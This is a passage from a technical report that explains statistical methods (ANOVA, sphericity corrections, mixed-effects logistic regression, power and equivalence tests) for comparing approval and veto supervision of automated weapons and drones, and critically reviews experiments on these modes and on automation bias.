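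*Analysis of variance* (ANOVA) compares the differences between conditions with the variation that would be there anyway. These invented data give the percentage of correct decisions by four operators who each worked under all three modes:

| Operator | Manual | Approval | Veto | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 82 | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| C | 74 | 86 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 86 | 92 | 92 | 90 |
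| Mean | 80 | 89 | 86 | 85 |

The twelve scores vary around the overall mean of 85. ANOVA measures this variation with sums of squared differences and splits it into three parts.

1. Modes: the mode means differ from 85 by −5, 4 and 1. Their squares add up to 42, and since each mean covers four operators, the sum of squares is 4 × 42 = 168.
2. Operators: the operators' means differ from 85 by −1, 1, −5 and 5. The squares add up to 52, and each mean covers three modes, so the sum of squares is 3 × 52 = 156.
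3. Error: if only the operator and the mode mattered, operator A would score 84 + 80 − 85 = 79 under manual control. The actual score was 78, which is an error of −1. The squares of all twelve such errors add up to 16.

The parts sum to 340, which is also the sum of the squared differences between the twelve scores and 85. Each part is then divided by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of values that could vary independently. The three modes have 2 degrees of freedom, the four operators have 3, and the error has 2 × 3 = 6.

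| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 168 | 2 | 84 |
| Operator | 156 | 3 | 52 |
| Error | 16 | 6 | 2.67 |

The test statistic F is the mean square for mode divided by the mean square for error, or 84 ÷ 2.67 = 31.5. Researchers write this as F(2,6) = 31.5. If the mode made no difference, an F at least this large would occur about 7 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0007). By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05.

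An analyst who treated the scores as coming from twelve different people would get a much weaker result. With one score per person, the analysis cannot separate an operator's general skill from chance, so the operator sum of squares, 156, becomes part of the error. The error mean square rises to (156 + 16) ÷ 9 = 19.1, seven times larger, and F(2,9) = 84 ÷ 19.1 = 4.4, with p = 0.047. The mode means are the same, but operator D's good scores and operator C's poor ones now count as unexplained noise.

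### Unequal variation and follow-up comparisons

Repeated-measures ANOVA assumes *sphericity*, meaning that the differences between people's scores in two conditions have the same variance for every pair of conditions. In the example, these variances are 6.7 for approval minus manual, 2.7 for veto minus manual and 6.7 for approval minus veto. Epsilon (ε) measures how far the data depart from sphericity. It is 1 under perfect sphericity and can fall to 0.5 with three conditions. Multiplying both degrees of freedom by ε makes the test stricter.

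In *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023) simulated experiments with three, four or six conditions, 10 to 300 participants and no real effect, so a 5% test should have given false positives 5% of the time. The uncorrected test's false positive rate exceeded 7.5% whenever ε was below 0.70, whatever the sample size. Correcting the test with either of the two usual estimates of ε, Greenhouse–Geisser or Huynh–Feldt, kept the rate between 2.5% and 7.5%. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse–Geisser for ε below 0.60 and Huynh–Feldt otherwise. They advise against relying on Mauchly's test, which many researchers use to decide whether a correction is necessary, because it misses small violations and is unreliable when the data aren't normally distributed.

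For the four operators, the Greenhouse–Geisser ε is 0.80, which lowers the degrees of freedom to 1.6 and 4.8 and raises p from 0.0007 to 0.002. The Huynh–Feldt estimate is above 1, so it makes no correction. Four people are too few to estimate ε reliably. A study with only approval and veto needs no correction, because there is only one difference between conditions.

A large F shows that the three means are unlikely to be equal, but not which ones differ. In pairwise comparisons, operators did 9 points better under approval than under manual control (p = 0.006), 6 points better under veto than under manual control (p = 0.005), and 3 points better under approval than under veto (p = 0.10). Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p by three, which gives 0.018, 0.016 and 0.31. The F of 31.5 therefore comes mainly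 from the poor results under manual control. An abstract that reported "a highly significant effect of supervision mode" would be correct, but readers could not reliably infer from it whether approval and veto differ.

A report should also give the *effect size*. The clearest one here is the difference in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Approval minus veto is 3 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 7.1. Standardised effect sizes are harder to interpret. Partial eta squared, which software often reports, is 168 ÷ (168 + 16) = 0.91 for the effect of mode, but as a share of all the variation the same effect is 168 ÷ 340 = 0.49. The three-point difference is 1.2 standard deviations if the analyst uses the standard deviation of participants' difference scores, and 0.8 with that of the scores themselves. Anyone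 comparing studies has to check which version each paper used.

### When the effect depends on workload

The earlier forecast was that approval and veto give the same results when operators can review everything, and different results when they run out of time. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose operators handle 90% of aircraft correctly under both modes at low workload, but at high workload they handle 80% correctly under approval and 86% under veto. Veto is 3 points better on average, but the difference is 0 points at low workload and 6 points at high workload. The interaction is the difference between these two differences, 6 − 0 = 6 points.

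To show that workload changes the difference between approval and veto, the analysis has to test the interaction itself. Researchers sometimes mistakenly infer an interaction because the difference was significant at high workload but not at low workload. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 fall on opposite sides of the threshold but may come from nearly identical differences. Testing the interaction takes more data because it combines chance errors from four means instead of two. With separate groups of equal size, detecting a 6-point interaction takes twice as many people per group as detecting a 6-point difference at one workload.

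The choice of workloads matters as much as the sample size. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, participants had two minutes to classify a set of objects. Their results fairly closely matched a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each object and the system guesses at any left over. In this model a person can finish ten objects, so performance is flat up to that number and falls beyond it. If operators behaved like this, an experiment with loads of 6 and 9 objects would find no interaction however many people took part, while one with loads of 9 and 15 might find a large one.

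### Where ANOVA misleads

ANOVA assumes that scores vary about equally in every condition and could take any value. Percentages near 100 violate both assumptions. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of an average accuracy of 90% with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%. The scale is also compressed near the top. Going from 80% to 90% correct halves the number of errors, and so does going from 98% to 99%, but ANOVA treats the first improvement as ten times as large. An easy mission can therefore hide a real difference between modes, or create an apparent interaction between mode and workload because nobody could score any higher at low workload.

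Rare errors cause a related problem, because they produce scores that look nothing like a bell curve. If a mission has three seeded errors, an operator's catch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If it has 32 aircraft that nobody should attack, and operators wrongly attack 2% of them, about half of the operators will have no wrongful engagements at all. Percentages also hide how much data they are based on, as *Analysis of categorical data from biological experiments with logistic regression* points out for counts of moving animals. An operator who catches 2 of 3 errors and one who catches 20 of 30 both score 67%, but the second figure is far more certain.

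Some analysts enter every aircraft as a separate observation. Singmann, in an introduction to mixed models, defines observations as independent if the probability of each value is the same whatever the others turn out to be. One operator's decisions are not independent, since a careless operator will probably miss several errors. If twenty operators each face ten errors, an ANOVA that treats their 200 decisions as independent will understate the uncertainty and be more likely to show differences between groups that don't exist.

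### Mixed-effects logistic regression

The usual remedy is *mixed-effects logistic regression*. It analyses each yes-or-no decision and takes into account who made it. If p is the probability of catching a seeded error, p ÷ (1 − p) is the *odds*. A catch rate of 80% means odds of 4, and 60% means odds of 1.5. The model adds effects together on the scale of the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit:

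log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × veto + operator + aircraft

Here "veto" is 1 in the veto condition and 0 in the approval condition. The constants a and b are *fixed effects*, which are the same for everyone. The operator term is a *random effect*, positive for people who catch more errors than average and negative for those who catch fewer. The aircraft term is also a random effect, positive for aircraft that are easier to judge than average and negative for those that are harder. Software estimates how much the two random effects vary.

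Suppose a is 1.39 and b is −0.98. A typical operator then catches 80% of errors on a typical aircraft under approval and 60% under veto. An operator whose random effect is +1 catches 92% and 80%. Switching from approval to veto reduces both operators' odds of catching an error by the same factor, but it lowers the better operator's catch rate by about 11 percentage points and the typical operator's by 20. The model never predicts a catch rate above 100%.

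If each operator works under both modes, the model should also let the effect of veto differ between operators. Otherwise, the average effect will appear more certain than it is. Such models may not produce stable estimates when there are few operators or almost no errors, so the plan should state in advance which terms to drop first.

The output is an *odds ratio*, here 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, or 2.67 if the division is reversed. *Mirror symmetry and aging* treats ratios of 1.68, 3.47 and 6.71 as equivalent to small, medium and large effects. On that scale, 2.67 is below a medium effect, even though operators with a veto would miss twice as many errors. Predicted percentages are therefore more useful than these labels for weapons.

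### How many participants?

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two proportions, a 5% two-sided test (one that would detect a difference in either direction) needs roughly this many independent trials under each mode:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. In each mode, the study needs about 80 seeded errors to distinguish catch rates of 80% and 60%, and over 1,100 aircraft that nobody should attack to distinguish wrongful engagement rates of 2% and 4%. The second sample must be larger because doubling the number of wrongful engagements, though it would matter greatly in the field, changes the rate by only two percentage points.

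These figures assume independent trials. If each operator sees three seeded errors, and a fifth of the variation in catching them comes from stable differences between people, a between-participant study needs 1.4 times as many trials (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2), or about 37 operators per mode and 74 in all. If each operator works under both modes, the stable differences cancel and about 21 operators are enough, provided carry-over is balanced and the mode affects everyone similarly.

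Adding trials helps less than adding people. In the between-participant study, an operator who sees three errors provides as much information as 2.1 independent trials, and one who sees thirty provides only as much as 4.4. Planning software such as *Argus* (2020) lets researchers weigh more participants against more trials each and see how practice, fatigue and carry-over would affect power. For a mixed-effects model, the safest method is to simulate the whole experiment a thousand times with plausible numbers and count how often the planned analysis detects the difference.

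### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

In the worked example, the difference between approval and veto was not significant, but the data were consistent with anything from a 1-point advantage for veto to a 7-point advantage for approval. The study was too small to show whether the two modes are equal. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

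An *equivalence test* can show that any difference between two modes is too small to matter, although no experiment can show that they are exactly equal. The researcher sets a margin, such as 5 percentage points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference as large as +5 and one as large as −5. If both are significant at the 5% level, the modes are equivalent within that margin. The researcher can also check this with a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

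In the example, the 90% interval for approval minus veto runs from about 0 to 6 points. Because it extends past 5, the data don't establish equivalence, and they don't establish a difference either. A very large study might find a difference of 1 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which would be statistically significant but too small to matter by the 5-point standard.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the researcher has to justify it beforehand. When no theory or practical consideration sets a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor basis for weapons research because a small study would have a wide margin, and researchers could declare two modes equivalent despite important differences. The margin should be based on how many extra wrongful engagements a commander would accept. If the only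 concern is whether veto is worse than approval, one of the two tests is enough.

Showing that operators are about equally accurate under approval and veto can take many trials. If they catch about 70% of seeded errors in both modes, showing that the two rates differ by less than 10 percentage points takes about 360 independent trials per mode at 80% power. If wrongful engagement rates are near 2% in both modes, showing that they differ by less than one point takes about 3,400 trials per mode at the same power. Few laboratory studies of weapon operators could support a claim that approval and veto are equally safe.

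### A checklist for published analyses

- Do the degrees of freedom fit the design? *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports F(2,54) for three levels of autonomy, which fits 28 people who each used all three. Separate groups totalling 28 people would give F(2,25).
- Is the number of observations far larger than the number of people? If so, look for a random effect for each person, or the analysis has probably counted one operator's decisions as independent.
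- If everyone used every mode, did each mode follow every other equally often, and does the paper give the first-session results separately?
- Did all participants reach the same standard before the scored missions?
- Did the researchers fix the main outcome and the exclusion rules in advance, and how many people did they exclude under each mode?
- How many seeded errors and wrongful engagements were there under each mode? A percentage without these counts could rest on three events.
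- Were scores so close to 100% that a real difference could not have appeared?
- With three or more modes, did the analysis correct for unequal variation? Fractional degrees of freedom are usually a sign that it did.
- Does the paper compare approval with veto directly, with a confidence interval and a correction for multiple comparisons, or does it report only an overall effect of mode?
- If it claims that the effect depends on workload, did it test the interaction?
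- If it claims that two modes performed equally well, what margin did it set, and does the 90% interval lie inside it?

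## How approval and veto compare in experiments

Few experiments with human participants compare approval and veto directly. Rebensky and colleagues did so in a study where participants supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers. Participants correctly identified almost the same share of soldiers under consent (approval) as under veto, but they corrected fewer of the drones' mistakes under veto. These two results seem inconsistent, and both are less certain than they appear.

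### Four missions with four drones

The 41 participants in the final sample each completed four five-minute missions, one per condition, in an order that rotated between participants. Their average age was 24, and more than half had never operated a drone. In each mission the drones flew past two soldiers without photographing them, and in every condition except manual they also mislabelled two. This made them about 92% reliable both at finding soldiers and at labelling them. The researchers told participants to expect roughly 90% reliability. At the end of each mission, participants chose a convoy route they believed was free of enemies.

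| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Correct identification differed significantly between conditions (F(2.41, 89.15) = 5.59, p = 0.003). In follow-up comparisons, participants did better under consent and veto than under manual control or advice (p from 0.001 to 0.017). Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other, nor did manual control and advice. Workload and distress followed the same pattern.

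Participants saw about two dozen soldiers in five minutes, which left roughly 12 seconds for each, and they were watching four camera feeds at the same time. Advice saved them little time, and one participant said of it, "I still have to manually check the picture". Under consent, the label was already in the menu, which saved a step for every soldier. The rise from 85% to 89% may therefore be due more to the time saved than to better judgment.

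### What the drones would have scored alone

The paper gives two totals for the number of soldiers in a mission. One passage lists 11 friendly, 10 enemy and 3 neutral soldiers, which makes 24. Another puts the total at 26, of whom the drones found 24. If the total is 24, the drones photographed 22 soldiers and labelled 20 correctly, so on their own they would have scored 83.3%. If it is 26, they labelled 22 correctly and would have scored 84.6%.

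Either way, participants with advice did about as well as the drones would have done alone. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who judged coloured dots, also did no better than their aid. Under consent and veto, participants and drones together beat the drones alone by 4 to 6 percentage points, a net gain of 1.0 to 1.4 soldiers per mission, when the drones had made four errors that a participant could have corrected.

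Participants corrected more mislabels under consent than under veto, and found more of the soldiers the drones had missed. Yet they finished only 0.6 points ahead, which is one extra soldier in about seven missions. The gap may be small because they made only slightly more of these repairs under consent, or because they lost correct labels elsewhere, by changing labels that were right or leaving items unconfirmed when time ran out. Under veto nothing could stay unconfirmed, because the drone had already submitted its answer. The second explanation would involve the same trade-off as the worked example with 100 objects. Rebensky and colleagues do not report how many correct labels participants changed or failed to confirm, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

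### How firm the results are

The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between consent and veto. The p-values for the other comparisons imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 points, depending on whether the researchers had corrected them for multiple testing. If the comparison between consent and veto was about as precise, consent could be up to four points better than veto or nearly three points worse. The worked example predicted a three-point advantage for veto, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect an effect of about that size.

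The evidence on mislabels is weaker. The text reports that the share of uncorrected mislabels rose with the level of automation and was highest under veto, but it gives no significance test. Each of the 41 people saw only two mislabels per mission, for a total of 82 in each condition. Distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 70% one would take about 290 independent trials per mode, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

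Participants found fewer of the missed soldiers under veto than in any other condition, including manual control, which left them the least time to look. Yet several had said that the veto gave them more time to scan the camera feeds. The earlier forecast left open whether operators with a veto would use the time they saved to check or would relax. This result suggests that they relaxed, though the paper reports no test of this difference either.

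The route choices add almost no evidence. The widest gap was between manual control, with four wrong routes, and advice, with none, and it would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two conditions were equally good. Consent and veto differed by only one person. Rebensky and colleagues nevertheless treat the route choices as a sign that the middle levels of automation support better battlefield decisions.

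Performance data from three of the 41 participants seem to be missing, and the paper does not explain why. The workload analysis has 3 and 111 degrees of freedom, and since 111 ÷ 3 = 37, it included 38 people. The identification test also fits 38 people once the correction for unequal variation is undone. The trust analysis has 3 and 120 degrees of freedom, which fits all 41.

The researchers' choice of whom to exclude matters more. Of the 49 people who finished, they excluded two for limited English and six as outliers on their trust ratings or on the number of photographs they took themselves. The supervision mode can influence both trust and the number of photographs. Participants could make up for the drones' misses only by photographing soldiers themselves, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most active supervisors.

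The researchers also used the number of photographs participants took as a measure of distrust, and participants took the most in the advice condition. But taking more photographs doesn't necessarily show distrust, because someone whose trust matches the drone's 92% reliability would still check for the 8% of cases it gets wrong. The overall test of trust was not significant (p = 0.06).

Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent is the "sweet spot" between workload and involvement. Participants rated it the most effective condition, although its lead over veto was not significant. The conclusion is plausible for labelling photographs but is a weaker guide for weapons, because the veto condition was level 7 and no weapon fired.

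### Earlier experiments with drones and missiles

Researchers studying this question in the early 2000s called approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control while people supervised up to four simulated drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, summarise that experiment and a 2004 follow-up. Operators had the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust under consent. Rebensky and colleagues suggest this was because manual control did nothing to relieve the operators and the veto did not keep them involved enough. This is the clearest result in favour of approval, but neither summary gives the size of the differences.

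The four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell seems to point the other way. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives its full results. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving air force officers or officer cadets, with only three working under each of the four kinds of support described earlier. Everyone completed a calm 30-minute session with 7 changes of plan and a busy one with 13. The mission score added points for targets destroyed and damage checked, and deducted points for mistakes such as striking a target that headquarters had cancelled.

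Operators with a veto had the highest scores. In the busy session they did significantly better than operators who received scheduling advice (p = 0.032), but not significantly better than the two groups with less help. In the calm session the four groups did not differ significantly.

The report's results chapter doesn't support the further claim in its summary that the veto condition had more "catastrophic events", meaning strikes on friendly targets. Operators made eight such strikes in the whole experiment, seven of them in busy sessions, and the difference between conditions was not significant (p = 0.878). In the busy sessions, the manual control and veto groups each made more of these strikes than the other two groups. Each participant had about five chances to make the mistake, so each condition had about 15, and one inattentive participant could have made most of a condition's errors.

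Strikes on cancelled targets are still the closest this literature comes to the cases that matter for weapons. Headquarters cancelled a target by sending a red message with an audible alert. Under veto, a drone that reached a cancelled target would attack it unless the operator intervened. Under manual control, a mistaken strike required the operator to order the attack rather than fail to stop it.

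Mitchell and colleagues also report that operators with a veto understood the current situation better than the others. They measured this by how long drones waited at targets because an operator had not noticed them. Under veto, the drones armed and fired without waiting for anyone, so the measure partly guaranteed the result. The researchers dropped a second measure, based on questions during the mission, because it disagreed with the first.

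The group that received scheduling advice did worst. The software highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested postponing deadlines. Operators responded by trying to repair the whole schedule, and kept requesting delays while other drones needed their attention. Mitchell and colleagues found this surprising because they regarded the condition as the closest match to Ruff's management by consent, which had done best. But the software in their experiment never proposed a shot and waited for approval, so the two results conflict only if scheduling advice counts as consent.

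Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Cummings and Mitchell on scheduling support as evidence that performance can fall sharply under management by consent (human approval) when workload rises. However, the task in the 2006 paper did not test approval.

Operators also make errors when their approval is required. The same review describes experiments by Dunlap (2006) in which software proposed plans for four, six or eight armed drones, and the operator could accept, reject or replace each plan. Operators became used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and they destroyed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

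Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied an earlier step, choosing which missile in flight to redirect to a new target. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could retarget after launch, and expected strikes of up to 128 missiles. Sixty-four engineering students used a printed table of missile data, alone or with icons marking the computer's suggested solutions. The experiment measured how quickly and correctly they decided. More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and the designers kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

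The computer could not act by default for either group of students, so the experiment tested recommendations. The reasoning behind it is still relevant to approval (level 5) and veto (level 6). Cummings and Guerlain expected the same danger at both levels, because the operator sees the computer's choice without having gone through the steps that led to it. If they are right, moving from veto to approval would not give the operator the missing knowledge.

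### Does a veto let one person supervise more vehicles?

A common argument for veto is that it lets a single operator handle more vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine studies and found that operators managed four or five vehicles when they had to approve mission decisions and had some help with navigation. Operators managed 8 to 12 only in studies that used veto for either mission decisions or navigation.

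The individual studies support this less well than the summary does. The largest number, 12, comes from Tomahawk missiles that navigated entirely by themselves, and the reviewers rated their mission decisions as consent. The study with 11 vehicles concerned air traffic control, which doesn't involve attacks. The study with eight involved munitions that coordinated with each other, using abilities that no fielded system yet had. Its mission decisions ranged from consent to veto. Automatic navigation could explain much of the increase.

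The reviewers warn that they assigned the levels afterwards, to studies that were not designed to answer their question. Their category for consent also combines advice (level 4) with approval (level 5). Most of the original researchers relied on expert observation to judge whether an operator was coping, so "12 vehicles" in one study and "4 vehicles" in another may reflect different standards.

Veto also saves the operator only the time spent approving each attack, not the time spent checking it. If checking an attack takes ten seconds and approving it takes one, an operator who checks everything can handle about 10% more attacks under veto. Doubling the number of vehicles would require much faster checking, fewer attacks per vehicle, or letting many attacks go ahead unchecked. The number of vehicles an operator can handle under veto therefore means little without the share of attacks the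 operator checked.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly examined neighbouring questions. *What is Human in Judgment?*, for example, is about advice.

In that experiment, published in 2026, 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They answered before and after seeing a sometimes wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. Participants always gave the final answer, so the experiment had no default action to compare.

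*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, comes closer to comparing approval with veto. Its 33 participants watched simulated videos of an unarmed ground vehicle delivering supplies, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. In one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and prompted the participant to let it continue or take over. In the other, the vehicle made these decisions itself, and participants could not intervene.

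The first arrangement works much like approval, because the vehicle waited for an answer. The second does not test veto, because participants made no decisions and did not supervise the vehicle. The experiment therefore cannot compare accuracy between the two. Participants rated their responsibility for the outcome at 3.9 out of 7 when the vehicle asked them and 2.9 when it did not (p < 0.001), with no significant difference in mental workload.

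When the vehicle asked, participants took over in 31.8% of cases if the drone's picture conflicted with the vehicle's own view, and in 7.6% if the two agreed. With four decisions of each kind per person, that is about 42 takeovers compared with 10. The road was clear in all these cases, so none of the takeovers was necessary. The missions also contained real obstacles, but the analysis left them out, so the results cannot separate good judgment from general caution. Taking over also required no extra effort, since the video ended as soon as the participant chose and nobody had to drive.

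Participants in the thesis rated the fully autonomous system as more reliable, at 5.1 out of 7 against 4.7 (p = 0.002), but this gap probably comes from the mix of videos rather than the supervision mode. Within each kind of video the ratings were nearly the same, at 6.6 and 6.4 when the two views agreed and 3.0 and 2.9 when they conflicted. The overall averages match almost exactly if the autonomous mission had six agreeing videos and four conflicting ones, while the analysis of the other mission used equal numbers of each.

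*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) includes both approval and veto. The study, from a US research network called the Systems Engineering Research Center, modelled a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. Rules determined what the simulated humans did, so the study predicts how people who behave that way would perform, but doesn't show that real people do behave that way.

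The rules also differed between the two arrangements. The simulated approver checked the AI's classification of roads as clear or mined, and became less demanding after each correct answer and stricter after hitting a mine. The simulated supervisor with a veto reviewed only the choice of route, and could reject the AI's fastest road if the next-fastest crossed terrain that the AI classified more reliably. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the task, the rules or the default.

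The arrangement, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Significance is easy to reach in a simulation, because researchers can reduce chance error by running more missions. The more useful finding is that enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines considerably changed the relative performance of some arrangements. An experimenter who tests approval and veto on a single map could therefore get a ranking that holds only for that map. The performance of human-AI combinations also did not always fall between that of the human alone and that of the AI alone.

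### The studies side by side

| Study | Design | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | Up to four simulated drones; manual, approval and veto | Performance, awareness, trust | Approval best on all three |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12 people, four armed drones; three kinds of scheduling support, or veto before firing | Mission score, strikes on cancelled targets | Veto scored highest; eight wrong strikes, with no significant difference |
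| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students; missile data with or without recommendations | Decision time and correctness | More automation did not necessarily help |
| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 people, four unarmed drones; manual, advice, approval, and veto after the action | Correct labels, errors repaired | 89.1% under approval, 88.5% under veto; fewer repairs under veto, untested |
| Andersson and Othman | 33 people, one ground vehicle; takeover requests or no supervision | Responsibility, workload, takeovers | More responsibility with requests; no comparison of accuracy |
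| Singh and Szajnfarber | Simulated humans crossing a minefield; several arrangements | Travel time, mines hit, classification errors | Ranking depended on the environment |

None of these studies shows real people catching more of the software's mistakes under veto than under approval. The two that tested both on people tend to favour approval, one on overall performance and the other on errors repaired. But requiring approval did not make Dunlap's operators careful. The experiments also give little support to the idea that moderate automation is always best, since advice barely helped in one drone study and did harm in another.

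Much of the disagreement could come from what the researchers measured. Mitchell and colleagues gave most of their points for destroying targets on time, which software does well when it fires without waiting for a person. Correcting a wrong label, however, requires a person to notice it. The same experiment could therefore find that veto is better for destroying targets on time and approval is better for correcting labels. The drone-labelling results may be a weak example of this.

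Differences in time pressure are another likely reason the studies disagree. The default should matter only when operators cannot review everything, and in the armed-drone experiment the conditions gave different results only in the busy session. Approval could therefore do better in one study and veto in another even if people behaved the same way in both. With three people per condition in that experiment, chance could also have this effect.

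The kind of veto may also matter. Participants could still correct a wrong label they noticed late, so the accuracy score under veto may have been closer to the score under consent than it would have been with a veto before firing.

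## When the supervisor follows a wrong recommendation

Requiring a person to approve every attack prevents a wrongful engagement only if that person rejects the wrong recommendation. Suppose air-defence software wrongly recommends attacking ten airliners, and the operators have time to examine all ten recommendations. If they agree with eight, the approval rule saves two airliners. Operators with a veto and the same judgment would save the same two. How often operators reject bad recommendations, and how often they reject good ones, can therefore matter more than whether the system attacks when they do nothing.

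### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists call the tendency to follow software against the available evidence *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, for example by agreeing to attack an airliner whose transponder is sending a valid code. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the software didn't report it. A bomber might dive towards the base without the software flagging it, and the operator might leave it alone although the dive is plain on the radar track. (The rule violations by commission and omission in the scoring scheme above describe what an operator did, whatever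 the reason.)

Approval and veto both give the operator a chance to prevent errors of commission, but neither helps with the unflagged bomber, because the operator has to notice the aircraft and start an attack unprompted.

A January 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one of several visible options, from cases where the other options never appear. If the software doesn't show an aircraft on the screen, the experimenter should count that as a software failure rather than an error of omission by the operator.

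Errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem the system failed to flag, may be more common than errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that alerts people to mistakes in prescriptions. Compared with no software, correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more of the mistakes than people working without it. They made 13.5% more errors of omission than of commission, although the difference was significant only for simple tasks with interruptions. A weapon experiment that plants only wrong recommendations to attack could not measure errors of omission.

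The same results suggest that an aid would reduce total errors if it was right more than about 60% of the time, assuming both effects stayed the same however often it was wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a higher threshold of 70–75%, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. Any weapon classifier fit for service should be well above both figures, so the harder problem is the few mistakes it still makes.

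### Why reliable software makes its errors harder to catch

Checking a recommendation takes time and usually confirms it. After two hundred correct recommendations, an operator with ten aircraft on the screen has good reason to use that time for other tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal, which for the battery would mean recommending "do not attack".

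Even an attentive operator may have good reason to defer to the software. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 90% of aircraft correctly, the software identifies 99%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 10.8 aircraft in every 100, and the software will be right about 9.9 of them. An operator who always defers will be right 99% of the time but will never catch a software error. Overruling the software makes sense only when the contrary evidence is unusually strong, such as a valid transponder code. Catching few software errors therefore indicates automation bias only if the experimenter has shown that the evidence was strong enough to justify overruling the software.

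Wrongful engagements can fall even when operators catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes. If the software makes ten mistakes per hundred recommendations and operators catch eight, two get through. If better software makes one mistake per hundred and operators catch only 30% of them, an average of 0.7 get through. The lower catch rate is therefore no reason to keep the poorer software. But a designer who measured the 80% catch rate with the poorer software and assumed it still applied would expect only 0.2 mistakes per hundred to get through, less than a third of the actual number.

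### Following random advice about whom to attack

The most widely quoted experiments on this subject are in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants completed 12 trials of the simulated drone mission described earlier. Each trial showed eight images, four with an enemy mark and four with a civilian mark. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which kind it was and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and finally they fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed with half of the first answers, regardless of whether they were right. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback on their performance.

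| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

UC Merced's own summary, *Study* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, so accuracy stayed close to its starting level. Over all trials, final accuracy was about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

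Participants were selective about when they followed the robot. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as in the other trials, participants gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which contradicts the researchers' finding that participants in that experiment also gave up wrong answers more readily. Either first answers were less accurate when the robot disagreed, or one of the published percentages is wrong.

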